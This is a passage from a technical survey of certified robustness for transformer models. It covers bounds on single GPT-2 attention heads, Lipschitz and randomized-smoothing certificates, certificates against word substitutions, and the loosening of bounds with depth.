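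| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The new certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in every case, with a gap typically 4 to 20 times smaller. The advantage was about fourfold with a fixed query. With a varying query, it grew with the radius, reaching 22 times over CROWN and 17.5 times over α-CROWN. More optimization did not help α-CROWN, whose median ratio to the new certificate changed by less than 0.1% between 20 and 500 steps.

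With a fixed query, however, CROWN's gap also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, though without a proof that it always does. The new method's advantage there was a smaller constant. Ataei did not compare the new method with zonotopes or with GenBaB's branch and bound. Zonotopes would be a useful comparison because, like the new method, they relax only the product of the two deviations in an attention score.

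The extra accuracy takes far more computation. With 5 tokens and a varying query, the new certificate took a median of 22 seconds, compared with at most about 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN. It took 115 seconds with 9 tokens and 382 seconds with 13. At 382 seconds per head, certifying all 144 heads at a single position would take about 15 hours on Ataei's workstation.

These times already include an exact simplification that reduces each token from 768 coordinates to at most 192, because a head uses the coordinates only to compute a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. But every token still adds 193 rows and columns to the matrix, so storing the matrix alone would take about 300 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens. Ataei proposes a version with many smaller matrices, whose total size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. It has the same proven error limit, but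 Ataei has not measured its accuracy in practice.

Numerical errors also matter, because the solver returns only an approximate solution. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on synthetic heads, the head could produce an output above the solver's reported maximum. Ataei therefore computes a separate upper bound that is valid even if the solver's solution is slightly wrong, and adds an allowance for rounding. The allowance is generous, but it does not rigorously prove the bound, as interval arithmetic would.

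### What the certificates leave out

The perturbation sets are placed at the input of one head. A change to the prompt passes through all the earlier layers and moves the vectors at many positions together. To certify a head in a later layer against such a change, a verifier would first have to prove that the resulting vectors stay inside the balls. Most word substitutions would probably move a vector by much more than 2% of its length.

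A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads followed by a feed-forward part. Adding the certified bounds for the 12 heads would give a valid bound on their combined output along one direction, but this bound could be loose because the heads may reach their worst cases at different inputs. The certificates do not cover the feed-forward part or the layer normalizations, so they do not bound the output of a complete layer or of the network.

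Certifying a single attention head therefore cannot show that GPT-2 keeps the same next token or generates the same text. The sampling method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses the next token, but without a proof. Ataei's first direction for future work is certification through several layers, using bounds that treat the nonlinear parts of a layer's operations together.

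## Sensitivity bounds and randomized smoothing for larger models

Linear bound propagation and zonotopes work through a network one operation at a time, so their running time and errors grow with the model. A certificate can also come from a single bound on how fast the model's scores change with the input. Researchers have certified much larger networks this way, but the largest of them contain no attention.

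### A radius from a Lipschitz constant

A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.2. Let the margin $m$ be the winning class's lead over the runner-up. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for $\ell_2$ distance:

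$$\text{radius} \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt2\, L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the top score falls by as much as the runner-up rises. If each changes by 1, the score vector moves a distance of $\sqrt2$ but the margin shrinks by 2. A margin of 3 with $L = 2$ gives a radius of 1.06.

Once $L$ is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the model, but finding a small $L$ is difficult. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid bound, though usually a very loose one, because no input gets the maximum stretch at every layer. Researchers therefore build networks in which each layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to produce large margins.

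A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an ordinary convolutional network, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Why attention has no such constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm. For any $L$, there is a pair of inputs whose outputs are more than $L$ times as far apart as the inputs.

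An example with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and let the tokens be 0, $R$ and $-R$. All scores at the first position are 0, so its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. If the first token changes to a small positive $x$, its scores with the other two become $xR$ and $-xR$, and attention shifts towards $R$. The derivative of the output with respect to $x$ at $x = 0$ is $(1 + 2R^2)/3$.

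| $R$ | Rate of change of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

The rate has no upper limit because $R$ has none. As in Ataei's hardness results, the problem comes from multiplying a query by a key. The softmax does not cause it, since its own Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2 for any number of tokens.

Real inputs are bounded because a vocabulary is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats it as a mild restriction to assume that all tokens lie in some ball, where attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. However, a certificate also needs this constant to be small, and the known bounds grow with the magnitude of the inputs and the length of the sequence, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

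### Local sensitivity of vision transformers

A certificate for one image needs only a bound that holds near that image, not everywhere. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) compute a number $\delta$ that limits how far the output can move from its original value when the input moves by at most $\epsilon$. The prediction is safe if the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,\delta$. Computing $\delta$ is easier than finding a Lipschitz constant for the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the input, which would have to limit the change in output between every pair of points in the ball.

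Their method, LoFAST, splits the change in an attention layer's output into two parts. The first is the change when the attention weights stay fixed and only the values change. This part is linear, so LoFAST computes its maximum exactly. The second part is the change in the weights multiplied by the new values. LoFAST bounds these two factors separately, and both bounds grow with the size of the input, so their product grows roughly with the square of that size, as in the three-token example.

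LoFAST's upper bound can be very tight for a single layer. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a search found an input that moved the output of one attention layer by 0.286, and LoFAST's bound was 0.294. An earlier bound based on a local Lipschitz constant was 197.

These results depend on keeping the inputs to attention small. Havens and colleagues left the attention formula unchanged but replaced layer normalization with a step that shortens only vectors longer than a set length. They also limited the weight matrices that produce the attention output and gave the feed-forward layers a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An ordinary pre-trained transformer has none of these limits.

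The table compares LoFAST with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for models with a hidden size of 128. Each figure is the share of images classified correctly and certified at the given $\ell_2$ radius.

| Layers | LoFAST, 0.02 | LoFAST, 0.05 | LoFAST, 0.1 | α,β-CROWN, 0.02 | α,β-CROWN, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 41.2% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 42.9% | failed |
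| 5 | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | failed |

α,β-CROWN certified more images at the smallest radius, but at larger radii it often failed because numbers overflowed, and it ran out of memory with six layers. LoFAST took less than 0.1 seconds per image, 120 to 220 times faster. Its bounds still compound from layer to layer, which is why almost nothing remains at a radius of 0.1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

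The two methods work well together because each certifies some images the other can't. Havens and colleagues ran LoFAST first, then ran the slower verifier only on the remaining images. On a three-layer model at a radius of 0.05, this raised certified accuracy from 14.4% to 20.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.5% to 29.5% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It also reduced the average time per image.

The same reasoning can produce test cases for other verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs attention networks whose margin at a given input exceeds the sensitivity bound, so they are known to be robust there. A verifier that reports a counterexample must be wrong. These cases partly fill a gap in the competition's soundness tests, which include no attention networks.

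### Transformers built to have a small constant

Designers can also change the transformer so that a small Lipschitz constant holds for all permitted inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They limited the size of the embeddings and of every weight matrix throughout training, removed layer normalization, and divided attention scores by the head dimension instead of its square root.

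Newhouse and colleagues also changed the residual connections. Adding a layer's output to its input can double the constant even if the layer's own constant is 1, so 12 such layers could give $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. They instead used a weighted average of the input and output, which keeps the constant at 1 if the layer's constant is 1.

On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required loosening the weight limits until the bound reached $10^{264}$. A margin of 10 would then guarantee a radius of less than $10^{-263}$. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller, since the largest activation observed in this model was only 160, but the certificate can use only the proven bound.

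Researchers have had better results with image classifiers, mostly by removing attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaces it with an operation that shifts some of each patch's features to neighbouring patches. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it can't amplify a change. The table gives the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Model | How it mixes information | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
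|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Attention based on distances | 41 million | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 49 million | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet | Convolutions | 49 million | 87.0% | 78.1% |

CertViT scores two tokens by the distance between them instead of their dot product. This form of attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the number of tokens.

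LipShiFT's figure may be too high because, when certifying, Menon and colleagues multiply the model's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate, which they describe as an empirical compensation. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, but the whole network runs at test time, so the reduction needs a proof. With a dropout rate of 10%, an unjustified reduction would make every certified radius 11% too large.

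Errors of this kind have invalidated certificates before. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that power iteration, a standard way to compute a matrix's constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates the constant and overestimates the radius.

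The largest models with Lipschitz certificates have 1 to 2 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained them on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and report that certified accuracy kept improving with size. They replaced attention with shifts because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. According to *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), Lipschitz versions of attention add computation and are hard to adopt in the software that commonly runs these models.

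### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no constant for the model itself. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the class with the most votes. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the radius in 2019:

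$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Brau and colleagues explain the formula as a Lipschitz certificate. A small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the probabilities can't change abruptly. Measured in standard deviations, each probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, for any model. In the example, the winner starts at 1.28 and the runner-up at −1.28, and each can move by at most 2 per unit of distance, so they can't meet before a distance of 0.64.

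In practice, the certifier estimates $p_A$ from a finite number of copies and uses a lower limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, this limit is about 0.866, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.55. The number of copies also caps the radius, even if the vote is unanimous. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence, the caps are as follows.

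| Noisy copies | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Such a certificate is not sound in the strict sense. At 99.9% confidence, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be expected to give too large a radius. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not a single run of the original model on the clean image.

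The noise is also much larger than the change it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically moves it a distance of about 194, which is about 300 times the radius of 0.64. The model has to recognize images with this noise added, which usually requires special training and lowers accuracy.

### Counting every vote on a full-size vision transformer

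For some perturbation sets, a certifier can count all possible votes instead of sampling them, which makes the certificate deterministic. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2022) considers an attacker who can change every pixel inside one square patch of an image. The method shows the model one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time and hides the rest, instead of adding noise.

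An image 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips, each with one vote. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the image) can overlap at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. At worst, the patch moves 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes.

The table gives the results on ImageNet, with the time in seconds for 1,024 images.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Certified, 2% patch | Ordinary time | Smoothed time |
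|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 0.67 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 0.95 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, a strip every 10 pixels | 81.8% | 68.3% | 36.9% | 0.95 | 3.2 |

ViT-B is a standard vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the models in the verification competition. The convolutional network takes about 223 times as long as usual, nearly a full run per strip, while ViT-B takes 33 times as long because it can skip the hidden parts of the image. Using every tenth strip reduces ViT-B's time to about three times the usual, with a small loss of certified accuracy. But the certificate covers only a single patch, and an attacker who changes every pixel slightly can affect all the votes.

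Brau and colleagues still consider the amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using randomized smoothing. But the method treats the model as a black box. The certified radius depends only on the noise and the votes, so the same formula applies to any number of layers and any kind of attention, even if the user can't see the weights. For an ordinary pre-trained transformer that is too large for bound propagation and has no useful Lipschitz bound, randomized smoothing may provide the only available certificate, though it is slow to compute and has a small chance of error. Gaussian noise requires continuous inputs, so smoothing over text has to change or delete words at random instead.

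## Certificates against word substitutions

Verification methods for text follow those for computer vision, which *NLP verification* describes as reasoning about the geometry of the data. This approach suits images because people barely notice a small change to every pixel value. Text has no comparable range of small changes, because replacing a word makes the embedding jump from one point to another.

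### Why a ball fits synonyms badly

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates and that four words had the following ones.

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | 0 |
| bad | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.36 |
| fine | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.51 |
| great | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.61 |

A ball of radius 0.3 around "good" contains no other word, so a certificate for it covers no substitutions. A ball of radius 0.62 contains both synonyms, but it also contains "bad", and substituting "bad" should often change the prediction. When the classifier's prediction does change as it should, no sound verifier can certify this ball, even if the classifier handles both synonyms correctly.

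Real embeddings have the same problem, because "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and often get similar vectors. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) therefore list the allowed replacements for each word. They take up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in a separate set of vectors, adjusted to keep words of opposite meaning apart. When they test the classifier, they also use a language model to remove replacements that make the text much less likely.

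Giving all synonyms the same embedding would ensure that swapping them never mattered, but it can also merge words with very different meanings, because synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and these with their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Enclosing the candidates in a box

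If each word has a finite list of substitutes, a verifier could in principle run the classifier on every combination. But for film reviews from IMDB, the lists allow a median of $10^{31}$ combinations per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* notes that if an attacker could use any token from a vocabulary of 32,000, there would be about $10^{90}$ texts of 20 tokens.

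Jia and colleagues instead enclose the embeddings of each word's candidates in the smallest box that contains them, then apply IBP. In the example, the box for "good", "fine" and "great" runs from −0.1 to 0.6 in one coordinate and from 0 to 0.5 in the other. It leaves out "bad" but includes the corner (0.6, 0.5), which is far from all three words. The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the candidates, is a triangle that fills only 44% of the box.

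The box fits much worse in more dimensions. A word and its eight neighbours span at most eight dimensions, while the pre-trained vectors that Jia and colleagues used have 300. They added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before the verifier draws the box, so that training could arrange the candidates to fit a box more closely. Without this layer, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

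Like Gowal and colleagues, they include the IBP bound in the training objective. The boxes start small and grow to full size during training. The table gives the results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the IBP-trained network, the two figures determine the true share of robust reviews to within one percentage point. For the other two networks, IBP proves almost nothing. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The main drawback is that accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

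The attack can also fool an ordinary classifier by changing a single word. The network correctly classified a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive after the attack replaced "found" with "discovered".

These networks were not transformers, but Jia and colleagues also derived interval bounds for dot products and the softmax. They tested the bounds on an older attention model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. With IBP training, the model reached a certified accuracy of 72.4% and an accuracy under attack of 73.7%.

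### Limiting the number of replaced words

With a box for every word, the verifier must cover attacks that replace all of the words. It should be able to prove more if the attacker can replace only a few, but IBP has no natural way to use this limit.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) represents the allowed inputs as a simplex, a many-cornered generalization of a triangle. The method covers replaced characters as well as synonyms. As Xu and colleagues describe it, if at most $\delta$ words can be replaced, the simplex has corners where one word moves $\delta$ times as far as its synonym. When $\delta = 2$, the midpoint between the corner for word A and the corner for word B is the text with both words replaced, so the set contains every allowed text.

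This works for a convolutional network whose first layer combines neighbouring words. But the first step of a transformer processes each position separately, so the interval for each word would be $\delta$ times as wide as necessary. Letting every word change gives tighter bounds.

Xu and colleagues used linear bounds to solve the problem. When the lower bound on the score difference is linear in the embeddings, each word contributes a separate term to it. The verifier can then evaluate that term for every candidate on the word's list, without enclosing the candidates in a ball or box.

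For example, suppose the bound is 0.7 for the original three-word text, and the worst synonyms for the three words lower it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With one replacement the bound is at least 0.2, so the prediction is safe, but two replacements can lower it to −0.1, so the verifier can't certify them. Xu and colleagues compute the minimum by going through the text word by word and storing the lowest value for each number of replacements so far. Because the terms add up, subtracting the $\delta$ largest reductions gives the same answer.

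The test used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a hidden size of 64, which classified SST-2 film reviews of at most 32 tokens. If every token in a 32-token review had eight synonyms, there would be about 240 billion ways to replace up to six of them. The table gives the share of test sentences that the model classified correctly and the verifier certified.

| Training | Bounds | No changes | Up to 1 word | Up to 3 words | Up to 6 words |
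|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| With IBP | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| With IBP and linear bounds | IBP, then linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

For the ordinarily trained model, linear bounds raise the number of certificates from almost none to a useful number. After certified training, they improve on IBP by less than one percentage point. The choice of training method therefore matters more here than the choice of verifier, if the user can retrain the model.

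The certified shares in the last two rows do not fall with more replacements because both models finished their training with pure IBP, which allows every word to change. The 76.6% in the third row holds for any number of replacements from the lists. Certified training reduced accuracy on unchanged sentences by about 3.5 percentage points, a smaller loss than in the IMDB experiment.

Linear bounds certified no sentences for an ordinarily trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Jia and colleagues suggest that interval bounds may be loose for such networks because the computation passes through many steps, and linear bounds may be loose for the same reason. A one-layer transformer has a much shorter path from each word to the output.

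### DeepT and deeper models

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* presents DeepT, the zonotope verifier, as the first method to certify transformers on long sequences in which an attacker can replace each word with any of its synonyms. The paper reports a high success rate on sequences where trying every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as running DeepT.

This factor limits how many combinations the sequences could have had. If DeepT needed a minute for a text, enumeration would need between 2 and 17 hours. At 1,000 combinations per second, that is 6 to 60 million combinations, far fewer than the $10^{31}$ for a typical IMDB review. Enumeration also settles every case exactly, so DeepT saves time on such texts but does not yet allow checks that would otherwise be infeasible. The results of Xu and colleagues show that success rates also depend strongly on how the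 model was trained.

Certified training with IBP is difficult in deep models because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT and got no usable result. The paper reports certified accuracies of 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB with a smoothing method. SAFER, an earlier method that smooths by replacing words at random, reduced accuracy on unchanged texts from 96% to 82% in the same comparison.

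Ataei's exact method for lists of candidates doesn't fill this gap because it handles word substitutions only for single attention heads in the first layer.

### safeNLP: verifying only the last step

Another way to handle a large language model is to leave it out of the proof and verify only the small classifier that takes its output. In safeNLP, a text benchmark that Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition, a language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, which a classifier with two layers and 128 hidden units then labels. The verifier has to prove that the classifier assigns the same class to every vector in a box.

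One task is to recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a machine. A developer might collect variants of the question, compute their vectors and draw a box around them. The classifier is smaller than the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017, so complete verification is often feasible.

The certificate covers only the classifier's response to the vector, not how the language model produced that vector. If a user rephrases the question, the new vector may fall outside the box, where the certificate doesn't guarantee the classifier's answer. Researchers call this mismatch between regions of vector space and sentence meanings the embedding gap.

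A simple calculation shows how hard it is to cover new paraphrases. Suppose the box is the smallest one that contains the vectors of $n$ variants, and a new variant comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, so it falls outside the box with probability $2/(n+1)$. If the $d$ coordinates vary independently, the new vector lands inside the box with probability $\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$.

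| Variants used for the box | 30 coordinates | 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | practically 0% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.00002% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 22% |

This is why reducing the vectors to 30 numbers helps. Real coordinates are correlated, so a box may cover more than this. But an attacker does not draw paraphrases from the developer's source and can look for one outside the box.

Widening the box covers more paraphrases, but it also brings in vectors of sentences with other meanings. Eventually the box includes a sentence from the other class, and any classifier that labels that sentence correctly violates the property. A developer can estimate coverage by checking how many held-out paraphrases fall inside the box. This doesn't guarantee that a new paraphrase will also fall inside, so the complete system of language model and classifier remains unverified.

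### Insertions, deletions and swaps

All the certificates so far, except the boxes around whole sentences, apply only when the number of words stays the same. Deleting a word moves every later word forward by one position. If "not" is deleted from "this is not very good", "very" becomes the third word and "good" the fourth. Balls or synonym lists at fixed positions can't describe this change.

Deletions alone are often few enough to enumerate. A text of 20 words has only 211 versions with up to two words deleted, including the original. But with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are up to 672,000 ways to insert one token and about 240 billion ways to insert two.

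Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, developed ARC, a method for certifying only recurrent networks against edits that the user defines as small programs. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends the idea to decoder-only transformers, the type used in GPT models, and covers insertions, deletions, substitutions, swaps and combinations of them.

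The connection to recurrent networks comes from the way in which attention adds up its inputs. For a fixed query, a program can compute the attention output by reading the tokens in order and keeping two running totals:

$$N_j = N_{j-1} + e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad D_j = D_{j-1} + e^{s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. After the last token, the output is $N/D$. A verifier can therefore enclose the totals for all versions of the first few words that use the same number of edits, and continue from that enclosure instead of from each version separately. It also has to keep track of how far the edits have shifted the remaining words, so that each word gets the correct position vector.

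The equivalence in the title applies to one layer. In a second layer, every key and value already depends on the edits before it, so the enclosures become wider. Paraphrases are even harder to certify because no short list of edits generates all the sentences with the same meaning.

### What counts as an unchanged answer

A word substitution leaves a classifier's answer unchanged if the predicted class stays the same. There is no equally simple test for a model that writes text. In 2019, Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where the output is a sequence of words.

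The strictest requirement is that the generated text stays identical. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, a verifier can prove that the text stays identical one token at a time. Once it has proved that the first token is the same for every allowed prompt, it can treat that token as fixed when checking the second. Every step has to succeed, so if the verifier succeeds for 99% of tokens, independently of one another, it certifies only about 37% of 100-token answers.

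Most users also don't need identical text. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" answer the same question equally well, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Counting changed tokens therefore doesn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

A developer can avoid the problem by asking the model to choose between fixed answers and comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" at one position. This turns the task back into classification, so existing verifiers apply. The certificate covers the choice but not any explanation the model writes after it.

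For some purposes, a developer can instead state a property that a program can check, for example that the answer never contains a particular password. The wording can then vary, but the verifier has to follow every continuation it can't rule out. If its bounds leave two possible tokens at each of 20 steps, it has to follow more than a million continuations.

Meaning is harder to specify. A developer could use a second model to judge whether two answers agree, but the certificate would be only as reliable as that model. If the model misses a wrong dose in a medical answer, a valid proof would still allow the wrong dose.

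Many systems also choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers without any attack. A useful certificate would have to limit these probabilities, such as by proving that a forbidden token never has more than a 1% chance of coming next. Bounds on the softmax can give such a limit for one step. The limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits for each step. Over 100 tokens, 1% per step adds up to 100%, which guarantees nothing, while 0.01% per step adds up to 1%.

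## What separates the verified models from working transformers

The certificates described so far cover very different models and make very different claims. The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Input | Allowed change | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifiers of Shi and colleagues | 1–3 | 4 | Up to 32 tokens, or 16 when two words vary | One or two embeddings, each within a ball | Sound lower bound on the radius | Average $\ell_2$ radius on Yelp of 0.483 (1 layer) to 0.072 (3 layers) |
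| Sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT of Liu and colleagues | 1–6 | 8 or 12 | Single sentences | One embedding within an $\ell_1$ ball | Sound lower bound on the radius | Radii up to 3.6 times the baseline's |
| Film review classifier of Xu and colleagues | 1 | 4 | Up to 32 tokens | Up to six synonyms | Sound proof or "unknown" | 77.4% of test sentences certified after special training |
| Lane departure model of Liao and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 10 time steps | One time step within a ball | Exact up to a numerical tolerance | About four minutes per input |
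| Largest-number models of Gross and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 4 numbers | Any input at all | Proved share of correct answers | 95.3% proved, 99.92% true |
| Competition vision transformers of Ladner and colleagues | 2–3 | 3 | 4 or 16 patches | Every colour value by up to 1/255 | Sound proof or "unknown" | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 selected images |
| GPT-2 heads of Ataei | Part of one | 1 | 5–13 tokens | Every token vector by 0.1% to 2% | Upper bound on one head's output | Median gap of 0.9% of the output's range at the smallest change |
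| ViT-B with smoothing | 12 | 12 | Images 224 pixels wide | One square of 32 × 32 pixels | Exact count of votes | 38.3% of ImageNet images certified |

Each result covers inputs of a fixed length and a single output, such as a class or the value of one head. In this table, the proofs that bound every operation in a softmax transformer cover at most six layers. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN-BaF on a 12-layer classifier, but the average certified radius was below 0.004. The certificate for ViT-B covers 12 layers because it only counts votes and doesn't need to bound the model's internal computations.

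The results can't be ranked because they measure different things. The 77.4% figure covers all test sentences, while the 123 images come from a set that excludes the easy cases. The factor of 3.6 is the best case in a comparison with an older verifier, CROWN-BaF. DeepT's 28-fold gain is also relative to CROWN-BaF, but it compares average radii and comes from different trained models. CROWN-BaF's own radius varied almost twofold between papers, even for nominally the same architecture.

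A fair ranking would require every verifier to run on the same weights and inputs. The competition does this for vision transformers, and in 2026 Ladner and colleagues published the competition's evaluation platform, which anyone can run on a local server. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, has no attention layers, so text transformers still lack a common test.

### How errors grow with depth

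Each layer passes its widened ranges on to the next, and the relaxation error in a product grows with the widths of both factors, so the error can grow quickly from layer to layer. As an invented example, suppose each layer doubles the true width of a range and the relaxation adds the square of the width it receives. A range of width $w$ then leaves the layer with a computed width of $2w + w^2$.

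| Starting width | Computed width after 3 layers | Computed width after 12 layers | True width after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.0080 | 59 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 41 |

After three layers, the computed width is within 4% of the true one in every row. After 12 layers, it is 24% too large in the first row, 14 times too large in the second and useless in the third. Good bounds on a three-layer model are therefore little evidence that the bounds on a 12-layer model will be good. Real layers don't follow such a simple rule, and a verifier can limit the error by using known constraints, such as the fact that attention weights never exceed 1.

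The forward mode that Shi and colleagues use inside attention adds to this growth. It multiplies the gap between the two linear bounds by the absolute values of the weights, so the gaps from different neurons always add up. Backward substitution keeps the signs of the weights, which lets some terms cancel.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measures how quickly bounds loosen when signs are lost. One of its methods for spreading a verifier over two graphics cards replaces some of CROWN's intermediate ranges with interval bounds. The paper compares this method with ordinary CROWN on feed-forward digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. With two layers, the final bounds agreed to seven decimal places. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. The looser bounds were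 still sound, but bounds that are off by hundreds can't prove anything about a digit classifier.

### Normalization

Most of the verified models lack the layer normalization of an ordinary transformer. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$f(x) = w\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + s},$$

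where $s$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it introduces no error. The difficulty is $\sigma$, which depends on the input.

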